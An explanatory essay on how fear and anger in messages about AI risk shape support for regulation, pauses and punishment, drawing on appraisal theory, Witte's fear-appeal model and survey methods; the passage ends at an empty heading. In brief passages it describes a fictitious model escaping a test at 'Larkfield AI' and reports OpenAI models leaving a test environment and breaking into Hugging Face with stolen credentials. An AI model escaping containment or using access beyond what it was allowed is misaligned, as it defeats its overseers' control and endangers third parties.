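# How Fear and Anger in Messages About AI Risk Change Policy Preferences

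## What it means to frame AI risk through fear or anger

Framing AI risk through fear or anger means presenting the dangers of artificial intelligence in a way that tends to frighten or anger an audience. These dangers range from harms that have already happened, such as AI systems breaking into other companies' computers, to outcomes that nobody has seen, such as humans losing control of AI altogether. Campaigners, journalists and legislators who discuss them have to choose what to emphasize, and their choice may affect which laws their audience supports. Psychologists and political scientists have studied such choices for decades, mostly on other subjects, such as terrorism, climate change and health.

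Suppose that an AI model escapes from a test at a fictitious company, Larkfield AI. Two people write it up.

> An AI model broke out of a test at Larkfield AI last week and got into a hospital supplier's computers. No patients came to harm. The next model will be far more capable, and nobody knows how to contain it. One day a system like this may get out, and nobody will be able to stop it.

> An AI model broke out of a test at Larkfield AI last week and got into a hospital supplier's computers. No patients came to harm. Larkfield's managers had gambled with other people's safety by switching off two safeguards to save time and brushing aside the engineer who objected.

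Both texts open with the same two sentences. The first then describes what could happen next, which makes it a catastrophe message, one that stresses how bad the outcome of AI could be. The second is a blame message, which names a person, company or government as responsible for a harm or danger.

Framing means making some aspects of a subject more prominent than others. In the strictest kind, only the wording changes and the facts stay the same, as when a surgeon tells one patient that 90 in 100 people survive an operation and tells another that 10 in 100 die. The Larkfield texts use a looser kind, in which the facts also differ. The blame message describes the safeguards, while the catastrophe message gives a forecast. If the two groups of readers end up with different opinions, the reason may be the facts rather than the feelings.

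### Content, aim and reaction

People who discuss "fear messages" and "anger messages" often confuse a message's content, the emotion its writer wants to evoke, and the emotion readers report. Anyone can check the content by reading the text, but the writer may not disclose the intended emotion, and finding out what readers felt requires asking them.

Readers may not feel the emotion a message was meant to provoke. A nurse who reads the blame message about Larkfield's careless managers may think of the suppliers to her own ward and become frightened. Another reader may become angry after taking the catastrophe message as proof that AI companies are reckless, though it accuses no one. A third may find both messages silly. The terms "catastrophe message" and "blame message" therefore describe only content, while "fear" and "anger" refer to what readers report.

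Real campaigns use both kinds of message. ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of AI more powerful than any person, company or nation, published a warning about catastrophe on its *Superintelligent AI* page in 2026. The group compares the danger to nuclear war and warns that such a system could arrive before 2030, that no method exists to control it, and that it "could cause the extinction of the human race". The group does not accuse any particular company in the warning itself.

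One example of a blame message followed a real escape by AI models. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had left an isolated test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control*). After news that a second company's systems had been affected, the US advocacy group Public Citizen singled out OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who was then in Washington. J.B. Branch, one of the group's directors, said Altman should not be allowed to leave the city until Congress had sought a public explanation from him.

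A lot of campaign writing appeals to both fear and anger. Bilge (2026), in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, a post on ControlAI's blog, criticised OpenAI for reportedly dismantling the team that judges whether its models are too dangerous, though OpenAI denied having done so. Bilge also warned that nobody can control the systems now under development. An experimenter who showed people that post could measure its overall effect but could not tell whether the criticism or the warning caused it.

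### Appraisals, and where an emotion comes from

Fear and anger are both unpleasant, and researchers sometimes group them as a bad mood, but they involve different appraisals, which are judgements about a situation, such as how certain it is and who controls it. *Beyond valence* (Lerner and Keltner, 2000), building on earlier work, describes angry people as sure about what happened, holding somebody else responsible, and seeing the event as under human control. Frightened people are unsure what is coming and see it as driven by circumstances. The Larkfield texts fit this scheme closely. "Nobody knows how to contain it" encourages the appraisals of fear, and the two switched-off safeguards encourage those of anger. According to Lerner and Keltner's appraisal-tendency framework, such appraisals carry over to later judgements, even unrelated ones.

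That theory depends on a distinction between integral and incidental emotion. Integral emotion comes from the issue a person is judging. Lerner and Keltner's example is the regret a gambler anticipates while deciding whether to bet. Incidental emotion comes from something that should be irrelevant, such as a film, the weather or a stressful exam. When a reader answers a question about AI law, fear about Larkfield's model is integral, while lingering anger about a parking ticket is incidental.

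Campaigns almost always use integral emotion, which is about the issue itself. Many laboratory studies instead use incidental emotion, which comes from something unrelated, because researchers can then change how participants feel without giving them information about the issue. Results from one setting may not hold in the other, because people sometimes discount a feeling once they notice that it is unrelated to the question. They have no such reason to discount fear of AI when the question is about AI.

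### What the audience could do about it

Neither Larkfield text proposes a remedy. Efficacy is the belief that a proposed response would work and can be carried out, and a writer can try to raise it separately from alarm. The organisers of a proposed march in Washington try to do this on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *March to Stop Superintelligence* page. They predict that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques, then point out that humanity has backed away from very large nuclear warheads and some of the most dangerous bioweapons. They also promise to hold the march only if 100,000 people pledge to come, since a small one could send the wrong message. A reader who accepts the prediction but doubts that a treaty is achievable has a high risk estimate and low efficacy.

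Policy responses can be roughly divided into precautionary policies, which aim to prevent harm by requiring testing before release or halting development, and punitive policies, which penalize the responsible party through fines or legal liability. The line is blurry because a company that expects to pay damages has a reason to be careful beforehand, and a survey question about "holding companies accountable" could refer to either type.

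In practice, campaigners mix catastrophe and blame messages with both precautionary and punitive requests. After faulting OpenAI and its chief executive, Public Citizen asked Congress to hold hearings and consider mandatory incident reports, independent safety evaluations and oversight before release, which are nearly all precautionary. In November 2026, the group's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) announced a suit against five named developers. Lawsuits are a standard way to hold wrongdoers liable, but this one aimed to stop development. An experiment that compares the two kinds of message therefore has to keep the request the same in both, or researchers will not know whether people reacted to the blame or to the proposal.

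### How a survey experiment works

In a hypothetical online survey of 1,500 adults, a computer randomly assigns 500 to read the catastrophe message, 500 to read the blame message and 500 to a control group. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average beforehand, in age, party and even traits the researchers didn't think to measure. Everyone then answers the same questions. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would produce, the difference must come from what they read.

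The meaning of the comparison depends on what the control group reads. If its members read nothing, or a page about gardening, the measured effect of the blame message includes the effect of learning about the escape. If they read only the two sentences that the Larkfield texts share, the comparison measures the effect of adding blame.

Researchers usually include a manipulation check, a question that tests whether the message produced the intended feeling. A good check measures fear and anger separately, since a message may raise both. Placing it early in the survey can draw people's attention to their feelings and so change their later answers, but the feeling may have faded by the end.

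Studies use different answer scales, so researchers often convert their results into standard deviations. The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely individual answers spread around the average, and the effect size is

d = (average in the message group − average in the control group) / SD

Suppose support for a pause in AI development averages 4.0 on a seven-point scale in the control group and 4.3 among readers of the catastrophe message, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Then d is 0.3 / 1.5, or 0.2. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average reader of the message is more supportive than about 58% of the control group, compared with 50% if the message had no effect. That is a small shift, but small shifts can matter when opinion is almost evenly split.

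Sample size determines how far to trust such a number. With 500 people per group, an estimate of d = 0.20 has a margin of error of about 0.12, so the true effect plausibly lies between 0.08 and 0.32. With 100 per group, the margin is about 0.28, and the same estimate would be compatible with no effect.

Now suppose that the blame message raises support by 0.1 in the larger study, which is within the margin of error of about 0.12. The catastrophe message raises support by only 0.1 more, and the margin of error for that difference is also about 0.12. The experiment therefore has not shown that one message works better than the other, even though only the catastrophe message had an effect larger than its margin of error.

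Campaign groups often run a different kind of test. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 people in the United States about 18 messages on AI. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four of the messages and picked the most and least compelling. This method ranks messages efficiently, but it has no control group and does not measure whether anyone's view of a policy changed. People who already agreed with a message could pick it as the most compelling every time they saw it.

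### When a feeling goes with an opinion

A single ordinary poll can show that people who are angry about AI also want to fine AI companies, but it cannot show why. The anger may have led them to want fines. It is just as possible that people who already wanted fines report anger because it fits their position, or that a long-standing distrust of big business produces both.

Experiments only partly solve the problem, because researchers randomly assign the message but not the feeling. Readers of the Larkfield blame message might become both angrier and more supportive of fines. But they have also learned that managers switched off two safeguards, which gives even a calm reader a fair reason to favour a fine.

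Researchers often respond with mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a message's effect passed through a particular feeling. Suppose the message raises anger by 0.5 points, and each extra point of anger comes with 0.2 points more support for fines. The researcher multiplies the two and attributes 0.1 points of added support to anger. Random assignment supports the 0.5 but not the 0.2, which is an association between a feeling and an opinion and has all the weaknesses of the poll.

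Incidental emotion, which comes from something unrelated to AI, helps researchers separate the effect of emotion from the effect of information. Researchers can ask a random half of their participants to write about something in their private lives that made them angry, and then ask everyone about AI. The writing task contains no information about AI, so it is much harder to attribute any difference in opinion between the two groups to facts. This method is less realistic, however, because no campaign works this way.

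### Five outcomes

"Policy preferences" covers several things, and a message might change one without changing the others. The questions below are illustrations. "AI lab" here means a company that develops the most capable AI models.

| Outcome | Sample question |
|---|---|
| Risk estimate | How likely is it, from 0 to 100%, that AI will cause human extinction this century? |
| Support for regulation | Should the law require independent safety tests before a powerful AI model is released? |
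| Support for a pause | Should all AI labs stop training more powerful models for six months? |
| Trust in AI labs | How much do you trust AI labs to put safety ahead of profit? |
| Willingness to act | Would you write to your representative about AI? |

Someone can become more worried about extinction but conclude that the situation is hopeless, so their risk estimate rises and their willingness to act does not. Trust in a lab has at least two parts, trust in its intentions and trust in its competence, because a person may think that a lab means well but can't contain its models. It is also much easier to say one would write to a representative than to do it.

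Regulation and a pause are the two outcomes that people most easily confuse. Regulation lets development continue under set conditions, while a pause temporarily halts the development of more powerful AI systems. The reactions that Ortutay and colleagues gathered after the Hugging Face break-in show how much the two can differ. Zahra Timsah, who runs an AI governance company, wanted safeguards in place before release, like the seat belts and brakes in a car that people will still drive. Nate Soares, co-author of a book that predicts human extinction from superintelligence, took the episode as a warning "to not make them smarter".

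A company can welcome rules while planning to keep building AI. According to the campaign site *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), OpenAI wrote to California's governor after the incident to ask for stronger requirements under the state's AI safety law, including shutdown controls and independent audits. Conversely, a person may want a halt because they expect regulators to be too weak. If a survey combines support for rules and support for a halt into a single score for "support for AI safety", a message that raises support for audits and lowers support for a halt could appear to have no effect.

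The word "pause" can also refer to different policies. Bilge quotes OpenAI describing its own "two-week pause" in one kind of training on models it meant to deploy, which it took while improving its security. Future of Life Institute's *The most urgent warning shot yet* (2026) reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked for the "tools" to slow down, which is a request for the ability to slow down later rather than for an immediate stop. ControlAI wants to prohibit superintelligence with no end date. A respondent could favour any one of these and reject the others, so a figure for "support for a pause" means little without the question's wording, including who would stop, what they would stop doing, for how long, and whether other countries would have to stop too.

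## Theories of how fear and anger change judgement

Two readers who agree on what happened at Larkfield may still want different laws, perhaps partly because of their emotions. Four theories of fear and anger are especially relevant, but researchers developed them to explain other things, such as why people ignore health warnings or join protests, so applying them to AI is an inference.

### The appraisal-tendency framework

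Lerner and Keltner took the appraisals in this framework from the psychologists Smith and Ellsworth, who had asked people to recall emotional experiences and rate them on six dimensions. Fear and anger are about equally unpleasant and hold people's attention about equally, but anger is high in certainty and control, while fear is low in both.

Certainty and control matter because earlier research found that hazards seem worse when people consider them poorly understood or beyond anyone's control. Fear encourages both impressions and so should raise risk estimates, while anger should lower them by discouraging both. Older theories, which sorted moods only into good and bad, implied that anger would make people more pessimistic, just as fear does.

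In Lerner and Keltner's *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001), fear and anger had opposite effects on risk estimates. The pattern is not entirely dependable. Only one experiment in *Fear From Afar, Not So Risky After All* (2021) induced the emotions rather than measuring people's general tendency to feel them, and in that experiment fear and anger made no overall difference to risk taking.

For AI, the framework implies that a frightened person will think a catastrophe more likely than a calm person would. If people want more precaution when they see more risk, fear should also raise support for safety testing and for a pause. An angry person should believe that somebody could prevent a catastrophe, and so think it less likely and feel less need for either policy. But anger also makes people quicker to blame and more willing to punish, so it should raise support for fines.

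Lerner and Keltner also describe two conditions that should stop these effects. The first is that the problem behind the emotion has been solved. In an experiment they cite, anger about a crime made people more punitive in unrelated cases only if the criminal had escaped punishment on a technicality. By this logic, readers who learn that a court has already fined Larkfield should carry less of their anger over to other AI labs, even if they still feel angry. The second condition is that people monitor their own reasoning, for instance because they expect to have to justify their decisions. Legislators often expect this, but the evidence concerns incidental emotion, not anger about AI itself.

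### The extended parallel process model

Health campaigners have long used fear appeals, messages that stress a serious and likely threat in order to persuade people to follow a recommendation. *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995) explains why some fail. In Witte's model, people who see a fear appeal make up to two judgements.

People first ask how severe the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial or remote, they stop there. Witte's example is radon, a gas that seeps into houses and can cause lung cancer. In 1988, US health officials urged most households to test for it. The tests were simple and cheap, but few people thought their own homes were at risk, and the response was minimal.

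If the threat seems serious, people judge the efficacy of the recommended response. Those who judge it high try to control the danger, as when someone who fears skin cancer and trusts sunscreen buys some. Those who judge it low try to control their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, dismissing the message as exaggerated or resenting it as manipulative. How serious the threat seems determines how strongly people respond, and their judgement of efficacy determines whether they try to control the danger or their fear.

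In Witte's model, the critical point is the level at which perceived threat begins to outweigh perceived efficacy. If people have moderate confidence in a remedy, more alarming messages help up to that point and backfire beyond it. In an earlier statement of the model, *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (1992), Witte attributed acceptance of a message to beliefs about threat and efficacy, and rejection to the feeling of fear.

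To find out which side of the critical point a person is on, Witte proposed a simple score:

score = standardised efficacy − standardised threat

People with positive scores should try to control the danger, and people with negative scores should try to control their fear. In a pilot study, 40 students read a message about preventing AIDS. Those with positive scores had more favourable attitudes to condoms, but their intentions to use them were not reliably stronger. Because standardising compares each person with the sample average, roughly half of almost any sample will score below zero, as happened in Witte's studies. Researchers can therefore use the score to compare readers, but not to show that a message has pushed a whole audience past the critical point.

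AI catastrophe probably belongs with the hazards that Witte classes as high in threat and low in efficacy, such as reactor accidents and radioactive waste, which people dread and feel they know little about. Witte cites a poll taken near two French nuclear sites after Chernobyl. Only 11% of respondents wanted information about the risk of accidents, while 40% wanted to know how the authorities would protect the public if one happened. The equivalent for a campaign about AI would be to spend less time on how bad the outcome could be and more on how a pause would work.

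The model therefore predicts that a message warning of catastrophe and offering a credible remedy will raise support for that remedy. If the message offers no credible remedy, readers may decide that the danger is overblown and lower their estimates of the risk. A reader may also find one remedy more credible than another, believing that a government could enforce safety tests but doubting that rival countries would all observe a pause.

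The comparison with health has limits, however. Sunscreen protects the person who wears it, but no individual can pause AI development. Ticking "support" in a survey also takes little effort, so feeling powerless may discourage people from writing to their representatives more than it changes their stated opinions.

### Affective intelligence theory

Political scientists have mostly studied how emotion affects the way people reach an opinion. *Applying the Theory of Affective Intelligence to Support for Authoritarian Policies* (Marcus, Valentino and colleagues, 2019) describes two modes of political judgement. Most of the time people rely on habit, including party loyalty and long-held convictions. In unfamiliar circumstances they may set habit aside, look for information and consider new options. Fear, which the paper equates with anxiety, moves people towards this kind of open deliberation,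 while anger makes them fall back on their convictions.

Marcus and colleagues argue that emotional reactions begin before conscious thought, and that people don't have to work through a series of appraisals before they feel anything. They also argue that these reactions run in parallel, so a single threat can cause fear and anger at once, and the stronger of the two has more influence on what people do.

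The theory does not predict that either emotion will push everyone towards the same policy. Suppose 30% of people who trust big business want heavy fines for AI labs, compared with 60% of an equally large group who distrust it.

| | Trust business | Distrust business | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 30% | 60% | 45% |
| Angry | 20% | 70% | 45% |
| Frightened | 40% | 50% | 45% |

In this invented example, anger makes both groups rely more on their existing beliefs, and fear makes them rely on those beliefs less. A researcher who compared only the averages would conclude that neither emotion had any effect. Marcus and colleagues found a similar pattern in France after the 2015 terrorist attacks. Anger strengthened the link between people's existing political leanings and support for the far right, and fear weakened it.

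Many people have not thought much about AI, so it is unclear which convictions anger about it would strengthen. MacKuen, Wolak and colleagues (2010), in *Civic Engagements*, associate anger with recurring conflicts against familiar opponents, and anxiety with unfamiliar circumstances. Unlike a model escaping from a test, a technology company accused of cutting corners is familiar, so the blame message may draw on opinions about big companies and government that readers formed long before they heard of Larkfield. MacKuen and colleagues also find that anxious people are more willing to compromise, which might lead some to accept regulation instead of insisting on a pause.

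Other researchers doubt that anxious people are so open-minded. Albertson and Gadarian, in *Anxiety and Democratic Citizenship*, agree that anxiety makes people look for information, but conclude that anxious people are drawn to threatening information in particular. They also argue that anxious people put more trust in relevant experts and government agencies and are more supportive of protective policies, though party loyalty still influences whom they regard as an expert. The University of Michigan's *People seek balanced political information to defend their positions* describes an experiment with 305 people during the 2004 US presidential campaign, in which anxious participants looked only at information from their favourite candidate unless they had reason to think that a balanced search would be useful.

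Researchers also dispute whether emotions shape policy preferences or preferences shape the emotions people report. Ladd and Lenz suggested that people may report whatever emotions fit the preferences they already have. Brader (2011) replied in *The Political Relevance of Emotions* that they had taken too narrow a view of the evidence. Because the dispute is largely about survey data, experiments that induce the emotions are a better guide to cause and effect.

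### Theories of collective action

Researchers who study protest have paid more attention to anger than to fear. *Toward an Integrative Social Identity Model of Collective Action* (van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears, 2008) combined 182 results from earlier studies of why people take part in collective action, such as demonstrations and petitions. In its model, people who identify with a group come to see it as unfairly treated and grow angry on its behalf. The anger prepares them to confront whoever is responsible. They are more likely to act if they also believe the group can succeed through joint effort, a belief researchers call group efficacy.

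Injustice, efficacy and identity each had a medium-sized association with collective action. Feeling that a situation was unjust predicted action better than judging it to be unjust. Most of the studies were correlational, though a smaller set of experiments supported the assumed direction of cause. Many studies also measured intentions or attitudes instead of participation, which is harder to observe. Agostini and van Zomeren (2021) later gathered a much larger body of research, with 1,235 results from 403 samples, and added morality as a fourth motive. Morality may matter for AI because people can object to a company risking others' lives even when they are in no special danger themselves.

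The model predicts that a blame message will make people more willing to act, especially if it includes a plausible plan. It does not predict which policy they will prefer. An angry and hopeful crowd might demand fines, safety tests or a pause, depending on what the organisers ask for.

It is also unclear which group people would identify with. Human extinction would affect everyone, so it creates no obvious division between victims and culprits. A message that blames a company creates that division by setting the public against the company. Van Zomeren and colleagues found that injustice and efficacy predicted action better when the grievance was sudden, like a new tax, than when it was long-standing, like discrimination. A new scandal at an AI lab would be a sudden grievance. In 2025, before the Hugging Face break-in, a writer from Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, argued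 in Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* that grievances about AI were still fragmented and that people were "more infatuated with AI than fearful of it".

This account of protest clashes with Witte's. Witte lists angry protests by people living near a nuclear reactor as one way of coping with fear when nobody seems able to control the danger. That makes protest a result of low efficacy, while van Zomeren and colleagues associate it with high efficacy. Both could be right if desperate people lash out at a company while hopeful people organise, but a survey that asked only "Would you join a protest?" could not distinguish these two kinds of protest.

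### What the theories predict for AI

The table gives the predicted effects of the emotions alone, leaving out the effects of any facts in the message. None of the theories is directly about trust in AI labs, so that row is the most speculative.

| Outcome | Fear | Anger | Do the theories conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk estimate | Higher under the appraisal-tendency framework; lower under Witte's model if people feel helpless and deny the danger | Lower under the appraisal-tendency framework | Yes, over fear when efficacy is low |
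| Support for regulation | Higher if rules seem workable; less dependent on prior convictions under affective intelligence theory | Lower if people see less risk; higher if rules are what an angry campaign demands; more dependent on prior convictions | Yes, over anger |
| Support for a pause | Higher if a halt seems achievable; otherwise little change or a fall | Lower if people see less risk; higher if a pause is what an angry campaign demands | Yes, over anger, and over fear when efficacy is low |
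| Support for punitive policy | No clear prediction, though helpless people may lash out at labs | Higher on average under the appraisal-tendency framework; under affective intelligence theory, mainly among people who already favour it | Partly, over who responds |
| Trust in AI labs | Lower if people see labs as the source of danger; possibly higher if they see them as the relevant experts | Lower, especially trust in labs' intentions | Yes, over fear |
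| Willingness to act | Higher with high efficacy, lower without it | Higher, especially with high group efficacy | Yes, over whether helpless people protest |

The most important conflict for campaigners concerns anger. If the appraisal-tendency framework is right, anger should weaken demand for precaution, because it makes people think a disaster less likely, but strengthen demand for punishment. A person can consistently want Larkfield's managers punished and believe that, with better managers, there would be little to worry about. A campaign that uses anger to build support for a pause might therefore end up with support for fines.

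The conflict is more serious for some policies than for others. Anger is directed at a target, and an industry-wide pause would also stop labs that had done nothing wrong. Readers who are angry with Larkfield might therefore prefer to revoke its permission to train new models, which would both punish the company and prevent further harm. A general pause would seem more fitting if the message blamed the whole industry for racing ahead.

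Theories about fear differ on what happens when people see no way out. Under the appraisal-tendency framework, more frightened readers should give higher risk estimates. In Witte's model, those estimates can fall again because people protect themselves by disbelieving the message. To test this, researchers could show everyone the same catastrophe message but tell only half of the readers how countries might verify a pause in AI development. If Witte is right, the readers who weren't told should be more likely to call the message exaggerated.

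### Facts and feelings in the same message

A message that blames a company for switching off its safeguards may raise people's risk estimates even if anger lowers them, because the news is also evidence that the company is dangerous.

Suppose a reader believes that a careful AI lab has a 5% chance of causing a serious accident in the next ten years and a careless one has a 30% chance. Before reading anything about Larkfield, she thinks there is a 20% chance that it is careless. Her overall estimate is

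0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%

The blame message convinces her that Larkfield is probably careless, and she raises that chance from 20% to 60%. Her new estimate is

0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 30% = 20%

The facts alone have doubled her estimate, from 10% to 20%. If anger then makes her somewhat more optimistic and lowers her estimate by three percentage points, she ends up at 17%. An experimenter who saw only the rise from 10% to 17% might conclude that anger increases perceived risk, even though it lowered it in this example.

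The facts could also reassure readers. Another reader may have assumed that nobody could contain such a model. From the blame message he learns that Larkfield had two safeguards, and he may infer that they would have worked if the managers had left them on. His risk estimate could then fall even if he felt no anger. The effect depends largely on what readers believed beforehand and whether they think Larkfield is typical of the industry or an exception.

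The facts in a message can also favour one policy over another. If safeguards work but managers switch them off, as in the blame message, a law that requires companies to keep them on is an obvious answer. If nobody knows how to contain the next model, as in the catastrophe message, safety rules seem less useful and a pause makes more sense. The blame message may therefore build more support for regulation and the catastrophe message more support for a pause, even among readers who feel neither angry nor afraid.

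Laboratory studies of incidental emotion largely avoid this problem, but a campaign needs to know the combined effect of the facts and the feelings, and the two may influence people in opposite directions.

### Tracing an effect through fear

Mediation analysis looks like a way to separate the two. Suppose a catastrophe message raises support for a pause by 0.25 standard deviations. It also raises fear by 0.5 standard deviations. Among people who read the same message, each extra standard deviation of fear goes with 0.2 standard deviations more support. The estimated effect through fear is

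0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10

The remaining 0.15 would then come from everything else, including the facts in the message and any other emotions. Nobody randomised the fear, so the 0.2 could be badly wrong, and so could the conclusion that fear accounts for 40% of the effect.

One reason is that frightened people are often angry as well. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, points out that if a study measures one feeling and omits another that is correlated with it, the estimate for the first will include some of the effect of the second. Suppose that fear has no effect on support for a pause, while each standard deviation of anger raises support by 0.4. If the correlation between fear and anger is 0.5, fear will appear to raise support by 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, the figure in the example. That correlation is realistic, since Lerner and Keltner found one of 0.48 between students' general tendencies to feel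 fear and anger. Researchers can measure anger and adjust for it, but they can't be sure they have thought of every other influence, such as a reader's long-standing distrust of technology.

People's opinions may also have come before their feelings, as in an ordinary poll. Asking about fear before policy helps, but people may have held their views on AI long before the survey.

The calculation can also mislead when readers differ in how much the message frightens them and how much fear changes their opinions. Suppose the message raises fear by one standard deviation in half of the readers, but fear doesn't affect their support for a pause. In the other half, each standard deviation of fear would raise support by 0.4, but the message doesn't frighten them. On average, the message raises fear by 0.5 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of fear raises support by 0.2. Multiplying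 these averages again gives 0.10, even though fear hasn't changed anyone's opinion. Randomising fear in a separate experiment wouldn't solve this, because that experiment would correctly find an average effect of 0.2 and the product would still be 0.10.

For reasons like these, *Yes, but what's the mechanism?* (Bullock, Green and Ha, 2010) concluded that such paths are much harder to identify than psychologists had supposed, even with experiments. Bullock and Green's *The Failings of Conventional Mediation Analysis and a Design-Based Alternative* recommends relying on the design of the experiment, by varying the ingredients of a message and seeing which ones change people's answers. In one version of the Larkfield story, for example, managers could switch off the two safeguards to save time, and in another a power cut could disable them. Only the first version gives readers somebody to blame,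 but it also shows that the managers were willing to take the risk, so a difference between the two groups could still come from that fact rather than from anger.

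## Experiments on fear, anger and estimates of risk

The appraisal-tendency framework predicts that fear raises risk estimates and anger lowers them. Lerner and Keltner first tested this on students. Lerner and other colleagues then tested it on a national sample of Americans in the weeks after the September 11, 2001 attacks. None of these experiments was about AI. The finding that fear raises risk estimates has held up fairly well since then, but the evidence that anger lowers them is weaker, especially for disasters.

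### The student experiments

In a study published in 2000, Lerner and Keltner recruited 97 undergraduates, who thought they were filling in questionnaires for several unrelated projects. The first questionnaire measured how prone they were to fear and anger, which psychologists call trait or dispositional emotion. The students reported how much things like snakes and enclosed places frightened them, and whether statements such as "Other drivers on the road infuriate me" described them. In a second questionnaire, they estimated how many Americans died each year from each of 12 causes, including strokes and floods. As a guide, they were told that car accidents killed 50,000.

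Fearful students gave higher estimates, and angry students gave lower ones. In earlier research, Johnson and Tversky had used the same list of questions after giving people newspaper stories, and those who had read depressing stories gave higher estimates. The result for anger suggests that not every unpleasant emotion has this effect. The reported statistics correspond to partial correlations of about 0.24 for fear and −0.20 for anger. (A partial correlation measures the relationship that remains after allowing for the other emotion, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.) Both correlations are modest, and the one for anger only just reached statistical significance.

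The researchers did not make anyone angry or afraid, so the study cannot show that emotion changed the estimates. Lerner and Keltner considered whether fearful students had simply led more dangerous lives, but noted that angry people are the ones who tend to live dangerously.

*Fear, anger, and risk* reported four more experiments. The first three again measured trait emotion, and the fourth induced fear and anger. The first gave 75 students a famous problem about two programmes to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. One programme will save 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Fearful students leaned towards the certain option and angry students towards the gamble, whether the problem described the outcomes as lives saved or as deaths.

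That experiment measured risk preference, which is how willing people are to gamble when they know the odds. The second measured optimism by asking 601 students to estimate their own chances of experiencing 26 good and bad events, compared with other people's chances. Angry students were optimistic, much like happy ones, and fearful students were pessimistic. The difference between risk preference and optimism matters for AI because someone can think a catastrophe is quite likely and still want to take the gamble for the benefits.

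The third experiment tested the role of certainty and control. Lerner and Keltner had asked a separate group how predictable and controllable each event was. They classed an event as unambiguous if it was clearly high or clearly low on both, and as ambiguous if it fell in between. The experiment compared students who scored unusually high on one emotion but not on the others. Lerner and Keltner predicted that emotion would have more influence on ambiguous events, because people have to decide for themselves how much control anyone has over them. Angry and fearful students did differ much less about unambiguous events than about ambiguous ones. Across the experiments, people's sense of control also statistically accounted for some of the effect of emotion, though this finding comes from mediation analysis and has that method's weaknesses.

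Lu, Efendić and Feldman, who later repeated three of these experiments, found reasons to be cautious about the original statistics. Some results in the first and third experiments had p-values of 0.055 and 0.08, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Lerner and Keltner had counted them as support by using one-tailed tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction. The third experiment also depended on students who were unusually prone to anger but not to fear, and such people are less common because the two traits tend to go together.

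### The national experiment after September 11

In November 2001, when Americans were worried about letters containing anthrax, Lerner, Gonzalez and colleagues surveyed a nationally representative sample of 973 people aged 13 to 88 for *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* (2003). Respondents took part at home through internet-connected televisions. A computer randomly assigned 327 to a fear group, 312 to an anger group and 334 to a sadness group.

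*Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center* (Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2003) describes how the survey induced the emotions. The anger group wrote about what made them most angry about the attacks, and why, in enough detail to make a reader angry too. They then saw a picture and heard an audio clip of people in an Arab country celebrating the attacks. The fear group wrote about what made them most afraid and received a warning about anthrax and bioterrorism. The sadness group wrote about what made them saddest and learned about a pregnant widow whose husband had died in the World Trade Center. These emotions were all integral, so the experiment was closer to a real campaign than the student studies.

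Everyone then estimated the chance, from 0 to 100%, that each of eight things would happen in the next 12 months, first to themselves and then to the average American. Three were routine risks: catching flu, becoming a victim of other violent crime, and dying from any cause. The other five concerned terrorism:

- being hurt in a terrorist attack
- having trouble sleeping because of the situation
- travelling less than usual
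- screening mail for suspicious items
- taking antibiotics against anthrax

Only the first of these five is a risk estimate in the ordinary sense. The last three are forecasts of one's own precautions.

Lerner, Gonzalez and colleagues found, in line with the framework, that fear raised risk estimates and plans for precautions, while anger lowered both. They found the same pattern for emotions people already felt as for those the survey induced.

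People in all groups saw a great deal of risk. Those living more than 100 miles from the World Trade Center estimated the chance of being hurt in an attack at about 20% on average, and those living closer estimated it at about 31%. Lerner told The Washington Post (2003) that even 20% would have required another September 11 "every day and then some". No major attack hit the United States in the following year, so anger made people less wrong, at least in hindsight. But Fischhoff and colleagues warn that judging who had reasoned better in November 2001 would require a formal analysis of the risk at the time.

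Many of these answers may not have been probability estimates. Of the people living within 100 miles, 44% put their chance of being hurt at exactly 50%, which Fischhoff and colleagues suspect often meant "I don't know" or "I don't want to think about it". People could easily give the same answer to questions about AI and human extinction. If a frightening message led one reader in ten to switch from "10%" to this kind of "50%", the average estimate would rise by four percentage points, even though nobody had worked out a new probability.

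#### Policies and the gender gap

The emotions also affected which policies people wanted. ScienceNOW's *Emotions Sway View of Terrorism Risk* (2003) reports that anger increased support for deportations and fear increased support for a more conciliatory foreign policy, even after accounting for people's politics. Later work on terrorism found a smaller role for fear. WashU's *Research shows anger, not fear, shifts political beliefs* (2025) describes three experiments by Eadeh and Lambert in which anger was the main emotion associated with a narrow shift towards conservative views.

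The 2003 policy results are hard to apply to AI. Deportation is punitive, and an angry reader might similarly want to fine an AI lab. But conciliation has no obvious equivalent, because a pause in AI development is a strict measure. The experiment does show that people thinking about the same event can prefer different responses depending on which emotion the survey encouraged.

Women gave higher risk estimates than men. On the five terrorism questions, the gap was about 10 percentage points after Fischhoff and colleagues adjusted for age, ethnicity, party and distance from New York. Lerner, Gonzalez and colleagues concluded that differences in emotion explained 60 to 80% of the gender gap, mainly because men were angrier.

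That figure is hard to reconcile with Fischhoff and colleagues' finding, from the same 973 people, that gender did not predict how much fear, anger or sadness respondents reported. Emotion can explain a gap between men and women only if they differ in emotion. The two papers may have used different measures, such as the feelings people brought to the survey and the feelings they reported after the clips. In any case, nobody randomised the emotional differences between men and women, so the 60 to 80% does not mean that most of the gap would disappear if women became as angry as men.

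#### Problems with the comparison

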